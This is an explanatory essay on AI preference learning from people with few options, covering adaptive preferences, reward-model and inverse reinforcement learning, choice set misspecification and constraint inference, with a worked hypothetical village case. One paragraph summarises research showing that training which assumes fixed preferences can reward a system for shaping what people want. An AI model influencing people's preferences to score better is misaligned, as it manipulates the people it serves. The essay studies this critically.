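# When AI systems learn preferences from people with few options

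## What a choice made from few options can show

A preference learner is any system that estimates what people want from their choices, ratings, comparisons or spending, and then acts on the estimate. Online shops and job sites use such systems to decide what to show to whom. Chatbot developers fit a reward model to human feedback, then use its scores of the chatbot's answers to guide training. Some schemes that allocate goods by demand work similarly. Most of these systems rely on revealed preference, the idea from economics that what a person picks is evidence of what she prefers. That evidence is harder to interpret when she had few options.

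In a hypothetical case, a woman sews garments at home in a village and is paid by the piece. An office in the nearby town employs clerks but hires no women from her village, so her only alternative is no paid work. A job-matching platform logs her sewing over many months and gives piecework a high score in her profile, treating it as work she likes. Her actual choice set (the options she could have taken) contains only sewing and no paid work. The platform's assumed choice set (the options its designers thought she had) also includes the clerical job, because the site listed it the whole time.

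The platform logs who took which job, then fits scores to the log so that jobs people often took score higher than jobs they passed over. It uses the scores to rank adverts, send offers or report demand to employers. Chatbot training also fits scores to data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as estimating a person's presumed reward function from a dataset of their stated preferences.

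To get from choices to scores the designer needs an assumption about how values produce choices. The usual one is logit choice, which machine-learning papers call Boltzmann-rational choice:

$$P(a \mid C) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{\sum_{b \in C} e^{u(b)}}$$

Here $C$ is the choice set and $u(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the person. The chance of picking an option is $e$ raised to the value of that option, divided by the sum of $e$ raised to the value of each option in $C$. The person picks better options more often, though not always, and picks two options about equally often when their values are close.

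Suppose the clerical job is worth 2 to her, piecework 1 and no paid work 0 (these numbers are invented too). With all three open, she takes the clerical job about 67% of the time, piecework 24% and no paid work 9%. With the office closed to her, piecework rises to 73% and no paid work to 27%. Now suppose the platform has logs for 1,000 women with these tastes, one of whom got past the office's rule. Of these women, 730 do piecework, 269 do no paid work and 1 is a clerk. A model that assumes all three options were open to everybody will score the clerical job about 5.6 below no paid work, when its true value is 2 above. If nobody had got past the rule, the best-fitting score would fall toward minus infinity.

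The same model correctly estimates the gap between piecework and no paid work. Under logit choice, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu, so the clerical job's absence from her options does not affect this estimate. Her record is therefore decent evidence that she ranks piecework above no paid work, but no evidence about the clerical job. The clerical job's false score comes from choice set misspecification, a mismatch between the actual and the assumed choice set. If the designer corrects the set, the model has no score for that job unless some other kind of data provides one.

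### Barred, unknown, adapted

So far, the woman has wanted the clerical job and the office has refused to hire her. This is a barred option. The log would contain the same entries in two other cases. In the first, the office would hire her, but nobody has told her so. The clerical job is then an unknown option, missing from her consideration set, which is the set of options she noticed and weighed. In the second, her taste has adapted. After years without a chance at office work, she has come to value it at, say, −0.5. Even if the office were open to her and she knew it, under logit choice she would pick the clerical job only 14% of the time.

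Correcting the choice set solves the problem of barred and unknown options. The designer shrinks $C$ to the jobs the woman could take, or to those she had heard of, so her choices no longer count as evidence against a job she never turned down. This doesn't correct for adapted taste, because the formula holds $u$ fixed while $C$ changes, and here the small $C$ has changed $u$. With a perfect choice set, a model would correctly infer that she now prefers to sew. Whether anyone should act on that preference is a separate, moral question.

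More entries of the same kind will not help us tell the explanations apart. Changes in her situation might, as might records from before the limit took hold. The table adds a fourth possibility, that she simply likes the work.

| Her situation | She hears of the job, nothing else changes | The office also drops its rule | What older records might hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred | She applies and fails, or knows better than to apply | She takes the job | Enquiries, rejected applications |
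| Unknown | She applies and gets it | Same | No enquiries; if asked, she had not heard of it |
| Adapted | She goes on sewing | She goes on sewing, at least at first | A higher ranking of office work, if the records go back far enough |
| Settled taste for piecework | She goes on sewing | She goes on sewing | The same ranking at a time when she could have chosen otherwise |

The bottom two rows both fit everything she does now, so no number of present-day choices could show which one is right. Statisticians would say that the model lacks identification. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), the philosopher H. E. Baber points out that even when a new opening appears, people with good reason to expect nothing may not take it straight away, because they doubt that it is real. Baber compares them with American workers who ask for coal-mining jobs because they doubt that the alternatives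 will come. A one-month trial of the new hiring rule would therefore lead us to classify such a woman as "adapted" when she was only sceptical.

### Where the idea of adaptation comes from

In La Fontaine's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes declares them unripe. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster calls the general process adaptive preference formation and uses it to argue against utilitarianism, which holds that society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. If the fox is kept away from the grapes, a utilitarian counts no loss, because the fox thought they were sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he will never get them, and it is hard to justify excluding him by citing an opinion that the exclusion produced.

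Elster admits that he cannot define an autonomous want, but he offers some signs that a want is not adaptive. If a person wants to do something, is free not to do it and knows that she is free, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. Wanting many things she cannot have is also a sign that her wants are not adaptive. He also proposes, "quite tentatively", a consistency condition: when the available options change, a preference may become indifference or indifference may become a preference, but no strict preference should reverse. His example of a reversal is a labourer who moves to the city and comes to favour the mechanised kinds of farming that he used to rank last. A preference learner with records from before and after such a move could check for reversals with a few lines of code. A reversal would indicate that adaptation had occurred, but not whether it occurred before or after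 the move. Elster allows that the move may have released the labourer from an old adaptation or that he may have adapted to his new surroundings.

The economist Amartya Sen came to the problem through poverty. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) lists reasons a deprived group may be calm: habit, ignorance that society could change, hopelessness, resignation, and a belief that the existing order is legitimate. People in that position benefit from limiting their desires to what looks feasible, because this spares them disappointment. But their deprivation then hardly shows up in any measure of happiness or satisfied desire, although they remain as underfed or overworked as before. A system builder has to separate the reasons on Sen's list, since ignorance of a possibility calls for information, but resignation may persist after people have it.

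In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of her book *Women and Human Development*, Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who shares much of Sen's approach, describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women were paid less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma did not protest because that was how things were. Nussbaum also describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They did not think their conditions unhealthy until a government consciousness-raising programme arrived. They then petitioned the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor. Their discontent had gone up, so a system tuned to minimise complaints would have scored the programme as a failure.

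The chapter also describes a survey that Sen uses, taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 45.6% of widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows. The figures are startling because widows in India tend to be worse off in health and nutrition. But Nussbaum is comparing the widows' answers with the condition of widows as a group, and she reports no medical examination of the women who answered.

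Elster's fox once wanted the grapes, but many of the women Sen and Nussbaum describe never wanted what they lacked, because they had grown up without it or been told it was not for people like them. This makes adaptation harder to find in old records, since a woman to whom nobody ever suggested office work has no earlier ranking to compare. Nussbaum also thinks Elster is suspicious of too many adapted preferences. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and giving that up did her no harm. She argues that distinguishing her case from Jayamma's requires an account of what people have a right to expect, which examining how the preference arose cannot provide.

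Baber disputes the diagnosis. On Baber's account, a preference is a disposition to choose, given the relevant information. Jayamma therefore prefers a better job because she would take one if offered, even if she spares herself frustration by not longing for it. Vasanti, another of Nussbaum's subjects, stayed with a violent husband because she expected to be homeless otherwise. When she left, her family took her back, against custom. In the terms used above, Jayamma's better job is a barred option and Vasanti's family home an unknown one. Baber's example of a real change of preference is the bank employees held hostage in Stockholm in 1973, who rejected officials' help and defended their captors after they were free.

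Baber's argument is a strong objection to inferring adaptation from mere acquiescence, but it does not settle how common adaptation is. The Andhra Pradesh programme taught women what was feasible and gave them a new standard of what was acceptable at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects. Neither Nussbaum nor Baber measured what the women would have chosen beforehand, and Baber faults Nussbaum for guessing at Jayamma's thoughts but guesses at them too. It makes sense for someone auditing a real system to look for options that people are barred from or don't know about before concluding that anyone's taste has changed, since those are easier to check.

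### Gabriel's objection

The philosopher Iason Gabriel carried this argument into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. His paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) considers six things a system could be aligned with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. He finds revealed preferences attractive because a system can access the data and economists have studied the method for decades.

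He then raises two practical difficulties. Many different reward functions can make the same pattern of behaviour optimal, so inference needs contestable assumptions about human rationality. Behaviour is also informative only about choices that people meet in real life (he has emergencies in mind, but the point applies equally to the woman's clerical job). He raises philosophical problems too. People want things that harm them, and they have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others should live. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes a later book of Sen's on how a life of misfortune reconciles people to deprivation, and argues that they may want less because they mistakenly believe they are not entitled to hope for more. A system that responds to such preferences would be acting on compromised data that reflects "entrenched discrimination".

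The argument is about justification. It holds that even a perfect fit to behaviour would not guarantee an ethical outcome, so it neither gives nor needs an estimate of how much of any dataset is compromised. But the mistaken belief in Gabriel's version matters a good deal to anyone building a system. Better information would correct the record of the woman's preferences only if she would change her mind on learning that the office must consider her application.

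### Entrenchment

Gabriel's worry is about the training data. A second worry is that systems act on the preferences they estimate, and those actions can affect the conditions that produced the data. Entrenchment is a loop in which a system's outputs preserve the limits that produced its training data. For example, the office hires no women from the village, so the log fills with piecework. The model then scores piecework high and clerical work low, and the platform sends sewing orders and no clerical adverts. The limit remains, and another year of data reflects it.

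The last link differs with her situation. If the clerical job is barred, the platform's demand report shows no interest from the village, which gives the office one more reason to keep the rule. If she doesn't know about the job, the missing advert is what keeps her from choosing it. If her taste is adapting to her options, each year of only sewing orders gives it longer to become fixed. Sen writes that inequalities often survive "by making allies out of the deprived". He thinks paid work outside the home is among the things that can sharply change how women in traditional societies perceive their own interests, so a platform that withholds the clerical job may be withholding what would have changed her mind.

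*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes a decision problem in which a person's reward function can change and the system's own actions can change it. It shows that training methods that assume fixed preferences may implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways they would not want. This is relevant to people with few options because a system scored on satisfying wants does better when people want only what it already supplies. The paper also compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and finds that each either leans towards undesirable influence or is too averse to risk. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that the target itself is the problem, because a standard of satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins compliance by shaping what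 they want.

These are arguments about what can happen. The loop requires every step, and in a real deployment any of them may be missing. The office may ignore the platform's reports. The platform may also serve a district where women do work as clerks, and its model may apply what it learned from their choices to the village. The woman may hear about the job from a cousin.

### The opposite error

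A designer who knows this can overcorrect and treat a real preference as the product of a limit. Perhaps the woman likes sewing, likes setting her own hours and would hate the bus to town. Or perhaps she once wanted the office job, thought about it, and deliberately trained herself to want what she had. Elster counts that last preference as autonomous because she shaped it herself, although from outside it is very hard to tell from resignation. A limit can also make an option more attractive because it is forbidden. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster 1986) describes such preferences as counter-adaptive. A woman who says she longs for the clerical job may therefore want it less once she can have it.

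According to the same essay, someone who defends adding up people's preferences as they stand can grant that adaptive preferences are undesirable. They can still reply that any institution built to weed them out would end up serving people who seek power. Elster hopes instead for public discussion in which people revise their wants themselves, but he concedes that those with the time and confidence to take part come disproportionately from the privileged. A platform that quietly discounts poor women's recorded choices, on the theory that poverty has distorted those choices, involves no such discussion. Its designers would be deciding whose choices count, and they could not tell from a log of jobs taken whether they were right.

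The error can also leave her materially worse off, even when the theory about her taste is correct. Baber argues that a least-worst option is still better for the person than anything below it, and that the remedy is to add better options. If the platform dismisses her sewing as mere adaptation and stops sending her orders while the office keeps its rule, she is left with no paid work, the one alternative her record shows she ranks lower.

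## Inferring a reward when the available options are unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, which is a number for each action in each situation, and a program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. For many tasks nobody can write the reward down, so engineers record people doing the task and look for a reward under which the recorded behaviour would be sensible. Most of this work concerns robots and cars, but a platform that infers a score for each job from a log of jobs taken is solving a one-step version of the same problem.

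Gabriel's point that many rewards fit the same behaviour holds here in an extreme form: a reward of zero for everything fits every record, since no behaviour then beats any other. Designers usually narrow the field by assuming logit choice. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a general form of it that Jeon, Milli and Dragan had proposed under the name reward-rational choice:

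$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r_\theta(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r_\theta(\xi)]\big)}$$

Here $c$ is the feedback a person gave, $C$ is the set of feedback she could have given, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that define her reward $r$. The grounding function $\psi$ gives the courses of events $\xi$ that a piece of feedback stands for (ticking "piecework" on a form might stand for a month of sewing), and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the reward over them. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she picks at random, and as it grows she hardly ever errs. With $\beta = 1$ and one fixed outcome per option, this is the formula the job platform used. The learner then works backwards with Bayes' rule, starting from prior beliefs $P(\theta)$ about what people value:

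$$P(\theta \mid c, C) \propto P(c \mid \theta, C)\, P(\theta)$$

The sum at the bottom of the first formula includes the options she did not choose, and each of them counts as something she could have had. If she is comparing two robot motions, $C$ is just those two motions. If she demonstrates a task, there is no list of the other things she might have done, so the designer has to assume one. Some methods infer preferences from the state in which a person has left a room, and for these $C$ is every state she could have brought about. If a family can't afford furniture but the designer includes furnished rooms in $C$, a robot using such a method would wrongly infer that the family likes bare floors.

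### The barred job, worked through

Suppose the clerical job in the invented case is now worth 3 to each woman, piecework 1 and no paid work 0. The office hires none of the 100 women, so they split 73 to 27 between piecework and no paid work, as before. The platform's designer again assumes all three options were open.

To keep the clerical job's score finite, the designer adds a pseudo-count, an imaginary observation of somebody taking the job. The job's score relative to no paid work is then ln(1/27), or about −3.3.

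| | True value | Score if all three are assumed open | Score if only two are assumed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paid work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Piecework | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Clerical job | 3 | −3.3 | None |
| Share who would take the clerical job if the office opened it | 84% | 1% | No prediction |

More data makes this worse. With 10,000 women and the same single pseudo-count, the clerical score falls to about −7.9. The score depends on the size of the village and the designer's choice of pseudo-count, and the women's opinions of office work don't affect it.

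Bayes' rule gives the same result without a pseudo-count. Suppose the learner starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the clerical job is worth 3 and that it is worth −2. If all three options were open, a woman who values the job at 3 would choose piecework 11% of the time, against 71% for a woman who values it at −2. One choice of piecework therefore moves the odds by a factor of 6.2 towards −2, the false hypothesis. A choice of no paid work moves them by the same factor. After ten women, the odds are about 80 million to one in favor of the false hypothesis, whichever of these two options each woman chose. If the designer had used the correct set of options, both hypotheses would predict each choice equally well and the odds would stay even.

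Real systems seldom score each job separately. They score features such as pay, hours and distance, and add up the scores. An error about one job then spreads to others. If women appeared to turn down a better-paid job with fixed hours, the model can fit that choice by lowering the weight on pay or on fixed hours. This also lowers the score of every other job with those features, including jobs the women could get.

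### Five ways to assume the wrong set

Freedman and colleagues open with the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the larger, cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The paper classifies such errors by where the best option lies and how the learner's assumed set of options compares with the person's actual set. The letter is A if the person could have chosen the best option, and B if only the assumed set contains it. The number is 1 if the assumed set is part of the actual set, 2 if it contains the actual set and more, and 3 if the two sets only partly overlap. There is no B1, because an assumed set that lies wholly inside the actual set cannot contain an option the actual set lacks.

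To measure the harm from assuming the wrong set of options, the researchers simulated a person and a robot in four gridworlds, which are maps of 20 by 20 squares. Some squares contain lava, one corner is the goal, and each step carries a penalty. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. For each class and map, the researchers drew six random pairs of actual and assumed sets, for 24 runs per class. In each run, the simulated person demonstrated the best route in her actual set. The robot then inferred the reward once with the correct set and once with the wrong one, and planned a route from each result. Regret is the true reward of the route planned with the correct set minus that of the other route. It can be negative because the wrong set sometimes leads to a better route by luck.

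| Class | Assumed set compared with actual set | Best option lies in | Mean regret (standard deviation) | A matching version of the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller | Both sets | 0.04 (0.49) | All three options are open; the platform leaves out piecework |
| A2 | Larger | Both sets | −0.04 (0.49) | The clerical job and no paid work are open; the platform also lists piecework |
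| A3 | Overlapping | Both sets | −0.001 (0.60) | The clerical job and no paid work are open; the platform lists the clerical job and piecework |
| B2 | Larger | Assumed set only | 0.228 (0.64) | The clerical job is barred; the platform lists all three |
| B3 | Overlapping | Assumed set only | 2.059 (6.38) | The clerical job is barred; the platform lists it and piecework, but leaves out no paid work |

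Median regret was 0 in every class, so the wrong set usually did not change the route enough to matter. The classes differ in their means, especially B3, where the worst run had a regret of 24.7, half of the class's total. With 24 runs per class, the means for B2 and B3 are both less than two standard errors from zero. The averages alone are therefore fairly weak evidence that B3 is worse than the others, and the mechanism the paper describes is a better reason to believe it.

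In the paper's example of the mechanism, the person has two poor routes, both with a lot of lava, and she takes the one with slightly less. In the B2 version, the assumed set also contains shorter routes with as much lava as hers, so the robot correctly infers that she dislikes lava but wrongly infers that she likes long walks. In the B3 version, her route is the longest in the assumed set and crosses the most lava, so the robot infers that she likes both when she dislikes both. This complete reversal can happen only if her choice is the worst option in the assumed set. It cannot happen in B2 if she had at least two options, because the assumed set then also contains whatever she rejected.

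A fifth gridworld tested a more realistic mistake. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, perhaps because the word "goal" suggests an end point, but the robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Regret was 0.666 in that one case.

### Where deprivation falls

Deprivation usually means that the best option is missing from the actual set. If the designer's list still contains that option, the error is B2 or B3. When the office refuses to hire a woman, the error is B2 if the platform lists all three options, and B3 if it draws its list from employment records, which have no entry for people without a job. Under B3, the log shows only 73 of the 100 women, all sewing, and the model scores the clerical job 4.3 below piecework when it is truly 2 above. The model can compare only these two jobs, so it cannot learn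 that women rank piecework above no paid work, as it correctly did under B2.

Freedman and colleagues note that a robot can easily detect an error when a person does something outside the assumed set of options, because it had treated that action as impossible. It should then fall back on some safe default. This check catches lists that are too short, but the women barred from the office all choose things on the platform's list, so their choices never trigger it.

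The paper also proves that misspecification can be harmless on average. Write $R(C_x, c)$ for the reward the robot earns after it observes choice $c$ and assumes set $C_x$. Suppose the person would make the same choice $c$ from either of two sets. Then the regret when $C_x$ is the actual set and $C_y$ the assumed one is

$$R(C_x, c) - R(C_y, c)$$

and swapping the two sets gives the same number with the opposite sign. If the sets are as likely to come up one way round as the other, the two cases cancel and expected regret is zero. This explains why A1 and A2 mirror each other in the table.

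Neither condition holds for the women in the village. A woman there would choose differently from the two sets, since she sews when the clerical job is closed to her but would take it 84% of the time if it were open. The theorem is about random errors, but the platform's errors run in one direction because it lists whatever employers post without checking whom they would hire.

Because A2 was mildly helpful in the experiments and B3 was the worst class, the paper suggests that designers should err towards assuming a large set of options. In the village, this advice helps the platform with the employment records, because adding "no paid work" moves it from B3 to B2 and restores the one comparison that the data can support. The advice harms a platform that had correctly listed only piecework and no paid work, because adding the clerical job gives that job a score of −3.3 where it had none before.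 A2 is not possible here because it requires that the women could have taken the best job. Adding any other barred job worth having would produce another false low score, so designers should check whether the women could have taken each option rather than rely on the length of the list.

The paper describes its random choice sets as unrealistic and mentions a plan to test sets based on actual human biases. Each run also used a single demonstration, whereas a platform's log repeats the same error for every woman in it. The gridworld figures are therefore probably a poor guide to how large the harm would be.

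### Inferring the limit

Instead of assuming which options a person had, a learner can try to infer which ones were missing. Researchers call this inverse constrained reinforcement learning. A constraint is a state, action or feature that a person must avoid, and the method looks for constraints that would explain why people did not do something better. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes a program that is given a way to score each route. The program samples routes that score better than the one a careful demonstrator took, and infers that something on those routes must be unsafe.

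Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this intuition into a ranking of possible constraints. The procedure starts with a known reward and a "nominal" model of the situation, one without the unknown limits, and then goes as follows:

1. Use logit choice to compute how likely each course of action would be if nothing were off limits.
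2. For each candidate constraint, add up the probability of all the courses of action it would rule out.
3. Discard any candidate that would rule out something a demonstrator did.
4. Adopt the candidate that rules out the most probability.
5. Repeat, and stop when a new constraint no longer improves the match between predicted and observed behaviour by more than a set threshold.

Step 4 follows from the formula for the likelihood of $N$ recorded courses of action under a set of constraints $C$ (in this formula $C$ holds what is forbidden, the reverse of its use above):

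$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} e^{R(\xi)}$$

The reward $R$ is fixed, so the product does not change. Only $Z(C)$, the sum of $e^{R}$ over everything still allowed, can change. Ruling out attractive options that nobody took makes $Z$ smaller and the record more likely.

In the invented case, the procedure correctly infers the office's rule from the women's choices, provided that the designer already knows the values 0, 1 and 3. The nominal model predicts that 84% of the women will be clerks, but none are. Forbidding the clerical job cuts $Z$ from 23.8 to 3.7, which makes every woman's choice 6.4 times as likely, and the model then predicts the observed split of 73 to 27.

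But the value of the clerical job is what the platform was trying to learn. Suppose the designer uses the platform's earlier fitted scores, which put the clerical job at −3.3. Under the nominal model, only 1 woman in 101 would then be a clerk, so forbidding the job reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the gap between two distributions) by about 0.01. That is below Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, so the procedure finds no constraint. It would find one only if the designer scored the clerical job above about −0.9. The barrier made the score falsely low, and the low score then prevents the procedure from detecting the barrier. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm made a similar but harmless error in their own test on a simulated grid. It missed a ban on a diagonal move away from the goal because no agent would have wanted to make that move anyway.

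One way to get the reward is to learn it before the limit exists. Scobee and Sastry tried this with 16 volunteers. They first learned a reward from people walking across an empty floor, then placed an obstacle there and inferred its position from the new paths. The method found the obstacle, but missed some of the squares it covered and added three false ones. A platform could do the same with logs from before the office adopted its rule, or from a district where it never had one. This requires that tastes stay the same while options change, which is reasonable for people walking around a box but fails under adaptive preference. The method also requires every demonstrator to respect the constraint. If one woman talked her way into the office, the method would miss the whole village's exclusion, because step 3 would discard the correct constraint.

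Later methods relaxed some of these conditions. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list of candidates with a neural network that estimates whether an action is allowed in a given state. Training raises the estimate for what the demonstrators did and lowers it for what the current simulated agent does, and a penalty discourages the network from forbidding too much. The agent then retrains under the new estimate, and the cycle repeats. The method scales to simulated robots with over a hundred state variables. It doesn't need a model of how the environment responds to actions, but it still needs a simulator and a known reward.

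The methods so far treat a constraint as absolute. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) infers soft constraints, which people satisfy on average but may sometimes break, such as an average budget of three units of energy per trip. Soft constraints suit limits like bus fares, or an office that hires a village woman once in a thousand applications. The algorithm alternates between finding the best behaviour under the current constraint and raising the cost of every behaviour found so far, while keeping the demonstrators' own average cost within bounds. In the idealised version, this continues until only the demonstrators' behaviour remains feasible. If the demonstrators had few options, the resulting model allows everyone only those options.

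The paper assumes that the reward is known because it is hard to tell whether a behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward or does both. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that most methods in the field treat rewards as observable and infer only the constraints, because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Even then, more than one constraint can fit the demonstrations, and methods usually prefer the smallest one that explains the behaviour. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, estimate how serious each violation is by learning from demonstrations that a person has sorted into groups from good to very bad, but they also start from a known nominal reward. Papadopoulos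 and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, balance caution against the chance of a higher reward, and they too treat rewards as observable.

### Rules to respect and limits to lift

These methods come from safety research, so they treat a constraint they infer as one to obey. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, an expert can cross either of two bridges and takes the longer route because there is a lion on the other bridge. The learner has no information about the lion, but it can infer that it should avoid that bridge for some unknown reason. The same inference from the village log would be that women there should avoid the office for some unknown reason.

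The learned constraints are meant to be transferred to other agents. Anwar and colleagues took constraints learned from a four-legged simulated robot and imposed them on a different robot with a different reward, and on a copy of the original with two legs disabled. Both new agents matched expert performance. The rationale is that constraints often belong to the environment, as a speed limit does, and so apply to everyone. An office's refusal to hire village women also belongs to the environment, but a system that transferred it would stop offering clerical jobs to next year's school-leavers, including those who like office work more than their mothers did. Transferred constraints can also be too broad. Two rival methods in the same experiment had zero violations after the transfer but earned even less reward than an agent that knew of no constraints, which suggests that they had forbidden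 far too much. An audit that counted only violations would miss this problem.

Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviours that are "infeasible or prohibited", and their example for a car has one of each: the power of the engine and a speed limit. The distinction does not matter for predicting what the car will do, but it matters a great deal to someone who might change the limit. The engine's power is a physical fact, the speed limit exists for good reason, and the office's hiring rule might need to be abolished. The algorithm outputs all of them in the same form, and the behavioural record gives no way to tell them apart.

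Separating constraints from rewards is still worthwhile, as a small example in the survey by Liu and colleagues shows. An expert always takes a path worth 9 and avoids a path worth 10. A learner can explain this by forbidding the better path or by giving it a penalty of slightly more than 1. If the path worth 9 then becomes somewhat worse, the learner with the penalty switches to the other path, while the learner with the constraint does not. The low score for the clerical job is a penalty of this kind. It wrongly implies that a high enough salary would get village women into the office even while the office refuses them, and that most would stay at home if the office dropped its rule. A model that stores "worth 3" and "barred" separately gets both cases right, and when the office changes its policy the designer can delete "barred" and keep "worth 3". The safety literature lacks a step in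 which somebody decides whether to enforce, ignore or try to remove each inferred constraint.

### When the rewards differ and nobody knows them

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) do not assume that the reward is known. They suppose that many people share the same constraints but want different things, as drivers obey the same traffic rules on the way to different places. They represent each demonstrator's behaviour as a point in a space of features, such as average speed or distance from other cars. If each constraint is a limit on a weighted sum of these features, then any mixture of two permitted behaviours is also permitted. The learner can therefore treat everything inside the smallest convex shape containing the demonstrated points as safe. An agent with a new reward then chooses the best behaviour within that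 shape.

The paper proves that the shape cannot be made larger without risk. For any behaviour outside it, some combination of rewards and constraints fits all the demonstrations and still forbids that behaviour. The paper also proves that the simpler method of learning one common penalty and adding it to each person's reward can fail even when the learner knows every reward, because in some cases no such penalty exists.

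In the village, the safe shape contains full-time sewing, no paid work and any mixture of the two, but not the clerical job. A platform built this way would never suggest office work to anyone there, however much she wanted it, because its safety guarantee covers only options inside the shape. This caution is sensible for cars, since an untried manoeuvre may cause a crash. Suggesting a clerical job usually leads at worst to a wasted application, although the result could be worse if a woman's family would punish her for applying.

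Varied demonstrators are promising as a way to detect limits, though. Suppose the platform's designer has reason to think that half the women in any village value the clerical job at 3 and half at −2. If the job were open, about 44% of women would take it. The chance that 20 women in a row would all turn it down is about one in 100,000, so if none of them works there, the designer has strong evidence of a barrier without knowing any individual woman's taste. Lindner and colleagues use a similar idea to show that their safe shape eventually fills out to the true one. Their result requires the demonstrators' rewards to come from the same distribution as the rewards of the people the system will later serve.

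It is hard for the designer to know the distribution of tastes. If the women's tastes have adapted together, so that they all value the clerical job at −2, there is a 49% chance that 20 of them would pass it up even if the office were open to all. The designer can then infer almost nothing from their absence about whether a barrier exists. Shared circumstances tend to produce shared tastes, so the assumption that tastes vary independently is least plausible among the most deprived people. Estimates from women who grew up with more choice would help, but using them means assuming that the village women would have had similar tastes given the same choice.

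### Preferences and planners

All these methods face a more general difficulty. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and blind spots. An observer tries to infer the reward from the behaviour alone. The paper assumes that the observer knows the behaviour completely, so further observation could not help.

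The first theorem states that any reward is compatible with any behaviour. For any behaviour there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward, so this planner can be paired with any reward. In the case of the woman who sews, this means that she would sew no matter what she wanted. A second explanation makes the person perfectly rational and gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, so the woman wants exactly what she does. A third reverses the sign of that reward and makes her perfectly anti-rational, so she hates sewing and always does what she most dislikes. An observer who cannot rule out any of these explanations may do great harm by guessing, because for any policy the observer follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

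Most of these explanations are silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner cannot rule them out by preferring simple ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of a behaviour can be turned into a description of that behaviour with a few extra lines of code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the behaviour's own shortest description. The silly explanations are about that short, because they consist of the behaviour plus a trivial planner or reward. A reasonable account of someone is longer because it includes her actual wants and biases. Flipping the signs of its reward and planner gives an opposite account of about the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is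 the shortest program. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about people that no observation of behaviour can supply.

A learner can easily mistake a limit on someone's options for a fact about her planner. A woman barred from the clerical job leaves the same log as one who could take it but whose planner never selects it. Choice set misspecification is one way the general problem arises, and repetition, such as months of sewing in a platform's log, makes it worse. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues showing that if a learner assumes people err only at random, seeing the same suboptimal action many times distorts its inference.

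A follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Its example is a poker player who calls a bet either because she wants money and expects to win or because she loves her opponent and wants to lose to him. Watching her in other situations would normally show which. Under the theorem, she could be motivated by love yet act in every situation as if she wanted money, but nobody would recognise such a person as human. People interpret one another using shared assumptions, for instance about when someone is angry or too drunk to think straight. The post proposes that researchers extract these assumptions and build them into the learner.

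In the replies, one commenter objects that the assumptions people use to read each other are no easier to identify than the preferences themselves. The post's author agrees but does not think the task is impossible, because a learner could look inside the brain or the algorithm. Two systems that behave identically may still differ internally in how they label outcomes as better or worse. The commenter replies that the concepts are not yet well defined and that neuroscience is not close to supplying the measurements. Another point in the exchange, which bears directly on deprivation, is that an AI should not act as though someone has certain values merely because other people's current models imply it, since those people may have bad information.

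The village's shared assumptions may be part of the problem. If the women's neighbours, the sewing contractor and the office manager all agree that village women are happiest at home, a learner that adopted the local consensus about what people want would adopt that belief too. Agreement among observers is good evidence that a man is drunk, but much weaker evidence that a woman is content if the observers have an interest in thinking so or have never seen her with an alternative.

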